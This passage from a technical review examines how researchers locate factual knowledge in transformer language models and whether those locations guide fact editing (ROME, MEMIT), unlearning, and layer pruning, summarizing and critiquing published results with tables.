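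The way out is to decide where a model will store something before it learns it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, collected 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. All their models had learned from older text. For each sentence, they:

1. picked a small random share of the MLP value vectors across all layers;
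2. trained only those vectors until the model had memorized the sentence;
3. asked each localization method to name the responsible neurons;
4. counted how many of the chosen ones it found.

They also ran a test on text that models had memorized naturally, where nobody knows the true location. They switched off the neurons each method identified and checked whether the model forgot that text but still remembered other memorized texts. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which makes the planted test more credible. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons identified by the best method in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens. But no method found neurons that mattered only for one text, and the model also forgot some of the other texts.

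Chang and colleagues' test with planted facts can't be used to check a claim about which layers store a fact, because every method had to select the same percentage of neurons in each layer. A method that correctly located the fact in the low layers would still have had to select the same percentage of neurons in the high layers.

### LACUNA

LACUNA uses the same idea to test unlearning, making a trained model lose chosen information. Boglioni and colleagues created 1B and 7B models containing the personal details of invented people. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a separate 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually at random. The eligible weights exclude the embeddings, the normalization steps and the last two layers. Training on a profile could change only the weights assigned to that profile's group, while training on ordinary text could change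 any weight. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorize enough.

The researchers then tried to erase three groups and keep the other three. They scored location by AUROC, which here measures how well the size or direction of each weight's change distinguishes the erased groups' weights from the rest (0.5 is chance). They tried several ways of measuring the change and used the best score for each method. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

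| Method | How it chooses weights | Tokens still correct, erased groups | Tokens still correct, kept groups | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | MLP output matrices in layers 4–8 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | Modules selected by their gradients | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | No selection; trains against the unwanted answers | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | Receives the true location | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

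No existing method scored above 0.516 on any of the four kinds of personal detail in either model. A method can suppress most of an answer while changing mostly the wrong weights, as SimNPO did.

OracleGrad is allowed to change only the right weights, so its location score doesn't show that it can find them. A method that altered 83% of those weights and nothing else would score 0.915. To test the more interesting question of how well the erasure lasts, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models again on other people's details, then prompted them 200 times for each of 100 erased profiles. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking phone and driver's license numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

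These results suggest that a correct location helps with erasure, but the methods also use different training objectives. Running OracleGrad's procedure on an equally large random set of weights would separate the benefit of the location from that of the objective.

A more basic limit is that LACUNA can't show which layer range is the right one to edit, because it scatters the planted weights evenly over depth. The weights to erase make up about 15% of every eligible layer. A method that changed every weight in layers 4 to 8 and no others would score 0.5, and so would one that did the same in layers 9 to 13. AlphaEdit's score therefore isn't evidence against looking for natural facts in layers 4 to 8. Boglioni and colleagues took that range from earlier work and didn't run causal tracing on their own models.

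### An experiment that could grade layer ranges

To test claims about depth, researchers would have to confine facts to chosen layer ranges during training. Dankers and Titov did this on a small scale by forcing 12-layer models to memorize wrong labels in two known layers. To do the same for facts, researchers could take an open 32-layer model, add the same number of spare neurons to the MLP sublayer of every layer, and then randomly divide invented facts into five groups.

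| Group | Spare neurons that may learn the facts | What an accurate method should report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Layers 4–9 | Low range only |
| B | Layers 12–17 | Middle range only |
| C | Layers 20–25 | High range only |
| D | The same number of neurons, spread over layers 4–25 | No narrow range |
| E | Layers 4–9 and 20–25, each trained to work without the other | Both ranges |

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a suitable training method. Text about a group's facts updates only that group's neurons, and ordinary text trains the rest of the model with the spare neurons switched off. The restriction should apply to the weight updates, not to the gradients passing through the network, because group A's gradients have to travel down through all the higher layers.

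Before testing any method, the researchers would switch off each group's neurons in turn. The model should lose that group's facts and keep the others. It should lose group E's facts only when both ranges are switched off.

Someone who doesn't know the assignments would then apply causal tracing, ablation or probing to each fact and name a range. Groups A to C should be the same size, so a method that always names the middle layers gets only a third of those facts right. Researchers should judge probes by where accuracy starts to rise, since the residual stream carries a fact upward from the layers that supply it.

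The training could make the model unusual. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that sending repeated and ordinary text to separate neurons made a model worse even before anyone removed the memorization neurons. Removing them also did more damage the longer the model had trained. Training on ordinary text with the spare neurons off should reduce the model's dependence on them, but researchers would still need to compare the result with a normally trained model. Even a perfect score would show only that a method can find a fact confined to one range, and facts learned in ordinary training may not be stored that way.

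Group C could be the hardest to learn. By layer 20, attention may already have copied the relevant information from the subject to the last token, so the high layers might have to supply the fact at the last token rather than at the subject. Causal tracing of MLP outputs at the subject would then miss these facts, even though it works for groups A and B.

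## Using a location to choose where to edit or erase a fact

The layer where causal tracing places a fact is a poor guide to the layer where an edit will work best, although much of the interest in tracing comes from its promise as a guide to editing. The best-known methods for rewriting facts do work, and they are based on a locate-then-edit argument. If the MLP sublayers in a few middle layers recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the argument goes, changing the weights of those layers should change that fact and leave most others alone.

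### How ROME and MEMIT make an edit

Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their conjecture that any MLP in the middle layers could store a given fact. They picked one of these MLPs and tried to write a new fact into it.

ROME changes only the second matrix of the MLP, $W$, which turns the activations of the sublayer's neurons into its output. It treats the whole list of activations as a single key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as the value stored under it. (In the account by Geva and colleagues, each neuron has a key and a value of its own.) Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

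1. Find the key. The researcher runs the model on "Eiffel Tower" after each of 50 short random texts and averages the activations at "Tower". This gives $k_*$.
2. Find the value. With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ at "Tower" that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower stays a tower.
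3. Change the matrix so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. The update is called rank-one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Applying the new matrix to some other key $k$ shows the side effects:

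$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's own key. If it is 0.1 for the Arc de Triomphe, the edit pushes that landmark a tenth as far toward Rome. Side effects therefore depend on how well a layer's keys separate similar subjects, so the choice of layer could matter even if the edit can work at every layer.

This calculation does not require the chosen layer to have stored the old fact, because step 2 can find a value strong enough to outweigh what the other layers add.

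MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can insert thousands of facts at once. It replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit over the whole batch of keys and values, and spreads the change over several layers. According to Hase and colleagues, MEMIT differs from ROME on a single fact only in spreading the change over several layers.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked at what happens inside a model after such an edit. In their example, one attention head in layer 15 originally copied the word "controller" from the subject to the last token. After a ROME edit in an earlier layer changed the answer to "Intel", the same head copied "Intel" instead. The edited model also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the original storage unchanged and add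 a signal that later heads pick up.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues tested the locate-then-edit argument one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each with five-layer windows of MLP outputs. They then used ROME to give each fact a false answer at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). The paper counts layers from 1, so layer 28 is the last. ROME usually edits layer 6 in this model, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts.

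Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If location matters, edits at layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing places near layer 6.

The researchers measured success with a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

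$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They also ran regressions over all the layers together, to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain.

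| What the regression uses | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the regression includes the layer, adding the tracing result explains only another 0.1 percentage points of the variance.

One could object that inserting a false fact is a different task from recalling a true one, so the researchers tried five editing problems and four methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The methods that edit five layers could target exactly the same layers as the five-layer tracing window.

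| Editing problem | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

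Fact forcing is closest to causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and aims for the same answer. Even there, the largest gain was from 0.634 to 0.666, with five-layer fine-tuning. The result for erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help remove it.

Most facts may be spread so widely that every edit hits part of them, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, ten-layer windows and a localization method that sets activations to zero.

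### What the layer term measures

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. The layer term therefore mostly separates layer 28 from the other eight, so the figure of 0.947 is weaker evidence than it seems that choosing the right layer is very important.

A rough calculation supports this. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a total variance of about 0.101 in the rewrite scores. If the average score were 0.98 at eight layers and zero at the ninth, that difference alone would produce a variance of 0.095, or 94% of the total.

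ROME writes the new answer at the subject's last token, and attention in a later layer has to carry it to the end of the prompt. Editing the last layer probably fails because no attention follows it, which has nothing to do with where the fact is stored.

The high scores also make it harder for tracing to predict anything, because at most layers the scores barely vary. But this ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the negative result, since tracing also added little on two measures where the layer left most of the variance unexplained. When the researchers scored ROME's edits on reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should stay the same, the layer explained 1.1% and tracing added about half a percentage point.

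Because of these same high scores, a successful edit can't confirm where a fact is stored. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that layer 6 stores a fact. If edits there succeed 99% of the time when the layer stores the fact and 98% of the time when it doesn't, one success raises that chance from 50% to 50.3%. A success would be real evidence only if edits failed at layers that don't store the fact.

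To explain their results, Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten other layers, whether earlier or later. They note that swapping a transformer's layers usually does a lot of damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream, and they leave this difficulty unresolved. The two findings may not conflict, because swapping moves everything a layer does, while an edit adds one strong signal for one subject.

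They also argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing still helped with choosing the token to edit, because it pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

The study covers short English prompts about simple relations, two models with at most 6 billion parameters, and a limited set of methods. The researchers also tuned each method's settings at layer 6 in GPT-J, which could have favored that layer over the others.

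The best layer can also depend on the editing method. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained a six-layer model from scratch on invented facts about 120,000 subjects. Activation patching at the subject pointed to the first layer's MLP, and ROME worked best there. But fine-tuning preserved the model's other facts better when it changed the last layers. The model and its facts were the same, so a single storage location can't explain both results.

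### One fixed layer for every fact

If tracing each fact doesn't help, choosing a layer for each fact may be unnecessary. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) proposes that a model has "golden layers", fixed layers that work nearly as well across a set of facts as the best layer for each one.

Researchers edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B on five data sets with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They tried editing each fact at every layer, then compared the average of the best results for each fact with the average for the one fixed layer that worked best overall. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, editing at the fixed layer produced 99.9% of the new answers' tokens in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The figures for Llama 2 were 96.7% and 96.9%. The gap was largest on WikiBio, which contains long biographical sentences.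 There, the fixed layer reached 82.6% against 89.0% in GPT-2 XL, and 85.4% against 93.0% in Gemma.

Datta and colleagues list only five of the 15 combinations of model and data set as having no statistically significant difference, although their table marks a sixth, Llama 2 on CounterFact. Significance is not a very useful standard here, since even the difference between 99.1% and 100% was significant for Llama 2 on WikiBio. The best layer for each fact is also an unrealistic target, because finding it means editing that fact at every layer. Most of the results can fairly be described as "close to the best possible".

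The best fixed layer depends heavily on the score, though. These are the best layers for zsRE, numbered from 0.

| Score | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the original prompt | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| New answer on a paraphrase | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Correct answers to questions that follow from the edit | 29 | 12 | 22 |
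| Average of all four | 16 | 7 | 19 |

In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer changes unrelated answers the least on all five data sets, probably because an edit there has little effect of any kind. Choosing a layer by side effects alone would mean choosing the one where editing is most likely to fail.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut called layer gradient analysis. For each sample fact, it calculates how the weights of layer $L$ would have to change to make the old answer more likely, and how they would have to change to make the new answer more likely. It then picks the layer where these two gradients have the largest total dot product:

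$$G^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old}_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on an answer and $\theta_L$ is the layer's MLP weights. The dot product is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. The method excludes layers with extreme scores before choosing one, so the result also depends on the cutoff for "extreme".

The mathematical justification is that a layer with a large gradient for the new answer needs only a small change in its weights, and a high score guarantees that this gradient isn't too small. But this argument supports using the new answer's gradient alone. When the researchers tried that on WikiBio, it did much worse in GPT-2 XL, with an overall score of 0.49 against 0.73, and picked equally good layers in the other two models. So the old answer's gradient can help, but the derivation doesn't explain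 why. If the two gradients point the same way, a small step toward the new answer also makes the old one more likely, which is an odd property to look for in an edit.

The next table compares four ways of choosing the layer for zsRE. The scores are plain averages of the four measures above. The paper's overall scores for GPT-2 XL in the first three columns are lower than these averages. "Trial edits" means testing every layer on about 10% of the facts. All the scores come from the other 90%.

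| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient method | Trial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.724 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 | 0.826 |

Causal tracing did better than random choice in all three models. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose its layer. Averaging over many facts can still identify a reasonable range of layers. But the random column is only the mean of three layers per model, so one bad layer near the end could lower it a lot.

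The gradient method beat tracing on the average score, but in Gemma the layer it picked left only 77% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 94% for the layer picked by tracing. Someone correcting a fact in a working product might well prefer the layer picked by tracing. Trial edits had the best average in every model, though by only 0.002 in Llama 2, but the gradient method was about 30 to 60 times faster than testing every layer.

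A layer chosen on one data set usually works on another, though the rate of successful rewrites falls by about 0.02 on average. The drop can be much larger. In Gemma, a layer chosen on CounterFact scored 0.68 on WikiBio, compared with 0.85 for a layer chosen on WikiBio. Choosing the layer using facts like the ones that will be edited is safer.

### A case where location may help: rules

Localization may be more useful for knowledge that takes several forms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics. They wrote each one as a formula, a description and a worked instance. One edit changes the geometric mean from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The model should then describe the mean as the square root of the sum, and give 5 for 16 and 9.

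In causal tracing of GPT-J, formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4 and instances in layers 13 to 15. Two Qwen models had similar peaks, at layers 3 to 5 and 12 to 14. In Llama 3 8B, both peaks were higher, at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. The researchers traced 1,000 examples of each form, but these were 200 examples repeated five times, so the evidence is weaker than 1,000 distinct examples would provide.

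Their method, DMLE, follows this pattern by making one MEMIT-style update in the early layers for formulas and descriptions and another in the middle layers for instances. Averaged over four models, it beat the strongest competing method by 50.2 percentage points on rule understanding, which measures consistency across the three forms, and by 13.9 points on applying the rule to numerical cases.

Most of the first gain has little to do with layers, as the researchers' own comparison shows.

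| Method | Rule understanding, Qwen2-7B | Numerical cases, Qwen2-7B | Rule understanding, Llama 3 8B | Numerical cases, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MEMIT | 19.6 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 26.6 |
| Separate updates for each form, all in one fixed range | 82.5 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 35.5 |
| Separate updates, in early and middle layers | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 40.4 |
| DMLE | 87.6 | 64.6 | 45.9 | 41.2 |

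In Qwen2-7B, rule understanding rose by 63 points before the researchers moved any update to a different layer range, probably because standard MEMIT edited each form on its own while the other methods combined the edits. Using two ranges then added only 2.4 points. It helped more with numerical cases, adding 13.3 points in Qwen2-7B and 4.9 in Llama 3 8B.

Those last gains are the best evidence here that a location can guide an edit. But Wang and colleagues compared their split with only one fixed range. They did not test two randomly chosen ranges or the reverse assignment, with instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones. Two updates in separate layers may interfere with each other less than two updates to the same matrices, wherever those layers are. The benefit would come from separating the updates if the reverse assignment did equally well, while a clearly worse result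 would support the tracing results.

### Erasing a fact

Erasure is a harder test of location because the fact must be removed, not just hidden. In Behemoth's synthetic data, Iofinova and Alistarh linked two relations so that the answer to one always determined the answer to the other. After they fine-tuned all the weights to make the model forget the first relation, it could still answer nearly all questions about the second, so testing only the first would have made the erasure look successful.

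*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports a similar problem in two open language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameter vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Directly ablating those vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks that try to recover it.

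Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, make the strongest case for choosing the location carefully. They distinguish the MLPs that look up a fact from the later components that extract it for the answer. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact remains in the residual stream, where an attacker might reach it another way. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from activations at different depths. Edits to these layers had fewer side effects than edits guided by other methods, including causal tracing. They also held up better when the question's format changed, and they made it harder to retrain the model on the unwanted facts. So location can matter a lot for erasure, even if causal tracing doesn't find the best one.

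In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They tried to erase facts about invented authors from two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used three localization methods to select the 10% of MLP value vectors most relevant to those facts, and changed only those vectors. Changing a random 10% instead gave a better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping everything else.

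The localization methods might just have picked the wrong vectors, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained the model on the facts it should keep.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the facts to be erased later.
3. They tried to erase those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

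Using the true location instead of a random one made no detectable difference with any of four unlearning methods. On a score that combines forgetting and retention, the true location got 0.593 and the random one 0.586 with one method in Llama. With another method, the random location scored slightly higher, at 0.625 against 0.619. All the p-values were above 0.3. Five runs per condition may be too few to detect a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

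The result doesn't show that every layer range is equally good for erasing a fact. As in LACUNA, the chosen weights were scattered over the whole model, so the "wrong" set also included vectors in the layers that held the facts. Testing layer ranges would require facts confined to known ranges, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether the erased facts would come back after more training, which is where Guo and colleagues saw a benefit. The right location may matter more for making erasure last than for changing the model's answers initially, and the LACUNA results gave some support to this idea.

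### Choosing a layer by trial edits

For someone who wants to correct facts, the most reliable approach is to test edits directly and use tracing at most to suggest where to start:

1. Collect facts of the kind that need editing, and check that the model knows them. Use about 100 to choose the layer and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Edit each of the 100 facts at every layer, restoring the original weights after each edit. In a 32-layer model this takes 3,200 edits. At the speed that Hase and colleagues report for GPT-J, this would take about five hours on one graphics card. Tuning the strength of the edit separately at each layer takes longer but makes the comparison fairer.
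3. Score the new answer on the original prompt and on several paraphrases. Then check that similar subjects, other facts about the same subject and unrelated facts haven't changed. Include questions that follow from the edit, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in after its move to Rome.
4. Decide in advance how to combine the scores. One reasonable rule is to require that at least 95% of unrelated answers stay the same, and then pick the layer with the best score on paraphrases. This avoids choosing a layer where the edit has no side effects because it has no effect.
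5. Test the chosen layer on the remaining facts, alongside the layer suggested by tracing and a few random ones.

If the model will need many edits, the trial should include the same number. When Datta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at the layer chosen by tracing, the model produced 97% of the new answers' tokens on zsRE with one edit at a time, but only 51% after ten edits in a row. For the layer chosen by gradients, the figures were 99% and 83%. The sequential test used only ten facts, so its results are rough.

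Erasure needs further tests before anyone relies on it, because a layer that does well on the first five steps can still fail them. The researcher should prompt the edited model for the fact in other formats, train a probe to detect it in the residual stream, and fine-tune the model on related material to see whether the fact returns.

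## Using a location to choose which layers to remove or compress

Researchers prune layers to shrink models and to study where models store knowledge. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model still does well on question-answering benchmarks after a layer is removed, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge those questions need.

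A layer can store a fact without being necessary for recalling it, because another part of the model may also supply that fact, as with layer 6 in the invented model. If the test score holds after a layer is removed, that shows only that the remaining layers can answer the questions on the test. This may be enough for someone who just wants a smaller model, as long as the test resembles the model's intended use.

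### Deleting the most similar block

If a block of layers adds little to the residual stream, the vector that leaves the block points in nearly the same direction as the one that entered it, and the next layer may cope without the block. Gromov and colleagues measure this with the angular distance between the vector entering layer $\ell$ and the one entering layer $\ell+n$:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

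The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. The procedure is:

1. Choose the number of layers to delete, $n$.
2. Run sample texts through the model and calculate the average distance at the last token for every possible block of $n$ layers. A 32-layer model has 25 blocks of eight.
3. Delete the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side of it.
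4. If necessary, repair the model with a little fine-tuning, which the researchers call healing. They used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

The smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers, although blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. As the researchers deleted more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then fell sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models.

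In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. In all the repaired models, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Gromov and colleagues conclude that shallow layers are probably critical for storing knowledge, while deeper layers matter more for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

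The steady rise in loss could also mean that deep layers hold many rare facts whose removal doesn't lower MMLU scores. MMLU questions cover academic subjects that appear in many training texts, whereas the loss depends on every next word, including obscure names and dates.

### What repair does to the argument

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule: delete the deepest layers except the last one. Before repair, MMLU accuracy fell quickly toward chance. After repair, it was about as high as with the similarity method. Whether the deep layers appear essential or dispensable therefore depends on whether the model is tested before or after repair.

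The researchers take this as strong evidence that fine-tuning helps the remaining layers work together and doesn't add knowledge. That is plausible, since general web text is an inefficient source for relearning MMLU answers. If it is right, a drop in score before fine-tuning is poor evidence that the deleted layers stored knowledge.

A good score after repair can also mislead, because fine-tuning can train the model for the benchmark. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B and repaired it with data similar to their benchmarks, including GSM8K's training questions. Afterwards, the model scored 115% of its original MMLU accuracy and 149% of its original score on producing valid structured output. It probably learned how to answer in the expected format. The unpruned model with the same fine-tuning would be a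 fairer baseline.

Repair can also work well whichever layers are missing. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) pruned models in several ways and then fine-tuned them. With 25% of the layers removed, choosing layers at random was competitive with more careful methods. If random layers are nearly as easy to replace as deep ones, we can learn little about deep layers in particular from a successful repair. The choice mattered more at 50%, where random removal scored 20.5 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), compared with 31.2 when layers were chosen by similarity and 42.2 when they were chosen by their effect on accuracy.

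### Similarity and importance

A layer that barely changes its input can still be essential. Suppose the vector at "Tower" has a length of 100, and a layer adds a vector of length 1 that represents "Paris", at right angles to it. The original vector turns by about 0.6 degrees, an angular distance of 0.003. If a later layer amplifies the added vector by a factor of fifty, the answer may depend on it completely.

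Hinostroza and colleagues prove that deleting the layer with the lowest cosine-similarity score (one minus the cosine similarity of a layer's input and output) can make every answer wrong. For any data set of distinct labelled texts and any small positive number, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly but mislabels all of them once a middle layer with that score, the lowest in the model, is deleted.

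The proof doesn't show that real models behave this way, but OLMo comes close. Its layer 16 has a low cosine score, yet deleting it reduces accuracy by an average of 66% across ten data sets. In the middle layers of three models, the correlation between similarity and damage was moderate in Pythia (−0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15).

The researchers also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking of 28 layers would get 96.4% of the exact ranks wrong, so this result is not as bad as it sounds, and the correlations are more informative.

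Their alternative is to delete each layer and measure the accuracy lost, after allowing for guessing:

$$R_\ell = 1-\frac{\max(A_{-\ell}-r,\,0)}{\max(A-r,\,0)}$$

Here $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ is its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. The procedure removes the layer with the lowest score, scores the remaining layers again, and repeats. Scoring again after each removal accounts for some interactions between layers.

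Results with the new measure weaken Gromov and colleagues' claim about reasoning. When the measure was used to choose which layers to remove from Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after 22% of the layers were removed, compared with 79% for the full model. GSM8K accuracy fell little after two deletions, so part of the immediate decline on reasoning tests came from the choice of layers.

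Measuring accuracy directly is slower than using cosine similarity. Pruning a quarter of Llama 3 8B took an average of 4.6 hours with direct measurement and nine minutes with cosine similarity. The results of direct measurement also depend on the data used. Choosing layers with a mixture of eight benchmarks gave an average accuracy of 65.0%, choosing them with general web text gave 50.2%, and choosing them by cosine similarity gave 60.1%.

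### Different tests favour removing different layers

Su and colleagues, who measured how the effects of removing several layers combine, also tested how repair changes the best choice. Their repair is a linear map $T$, fitted without further training of the model. If $m$ is the MLP output of the last layer before the gap, $y$ is the rest of the residual stream there, and $h$ is the vector that originally left the deleted block, the map makes

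$$y + mT \approx h$$

The new weights fold into the existing MLP matrix in most models, so the repair adds no parameters.

Without repair, removing eight layers as one block gave a perplexity 18% to 252% higher than the best combination of two-layer groups, depending on the model. With repair, a single block was often the best choice and was within 5% of the best in 13 of 18 cases. A researcher who ranks candidates before repair may therefore reject the ones that would work best afterwards.

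The choice of test mattered even more. Su and colleagues removed eight of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers in several ways and applied the same kind of repair each time.

| How they chose the eight layers | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average on five reasoning and common-sense tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, nothing removed | 13.7 | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Block with the most similar input and output | 40.4 | 57.2% | 66.3% |
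| Search for the lowest perplexity | 22.6 | 55.4% | 27.0% |
| Search for accuracy on the five tests | 34.6 | 61.2% | 48.4% |

The search for low perplexity removed middle layers, and MMLU accuracy fell almost to chance. Removing a deep block preserved MMLU accuracy but nearly tripled perplexity. From the MMLU results alone, a reader could conclude that the middle layers store the knowledge, even though they look like the safest layers to remove when judged by perplexity.

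A formatting problem doesn't fully explain the low MMLU score. In this model and in Qwen3-14B, the versions chosen for low perplexity still put 80% to 93% of their probability on the four answer letters, and none chose any one letter for more than 56% of the questions. But the low score doesn't show that the middle layers store the facts, because those layers could be needed to match a fact to the right option.

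### Choosing an answer and producing one

Most multiple-choice benchmarks use software that calculates the probability the model gives each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this likelihood scoring with generation, in which the model writes its answer. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU with both methods.

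When answers were scored by likelihood, almost all the damage came from deleting the earliest layers, but when the model had to generate answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops. Both methods used the same questions, so the difference can't be due to which facts they covered.

Song and colleagues then tested other abilities in Llama 3.1 8B. On a task of finding the value paired with a given key, deleting one of the first few layers cut accuracy by up to 0.8, while deleting later layers had almost no effect. HellaSwag showed a similar pattern, with losses of up to 0.3. On GSM8K, deleting middle or deep layers could be very damaging, and in Qwen3-8B the worst deletions cut accuracy by more than 0.5.

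Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers and that reasoning relies on deeper ones. However, they used likelihood scoring for the retrieval task and HellaSwag, and generation for GSM8K. Their own MMLU experiment shows that switching from likelihood scoring to generation can by itself make deep layers look more important. They also use HellaSwag as evidence that knowledge tasks rely on shallow layers, whereas Gromov and colleagues use it as evidence that reasoning relies on deep ones.

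Having a pruned model generate text doesn't always reveal damage. When Gromov and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy stayed fairly flat under pruning. Their model's much larger size may have made it more robust.

Nor do all the losses come from having to write a long answer. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers written by the unpruned versions. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required generation. Training every weight on GSM8K's training questions did not close the gap:

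| Model | Before pruning | Pruned | Best after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

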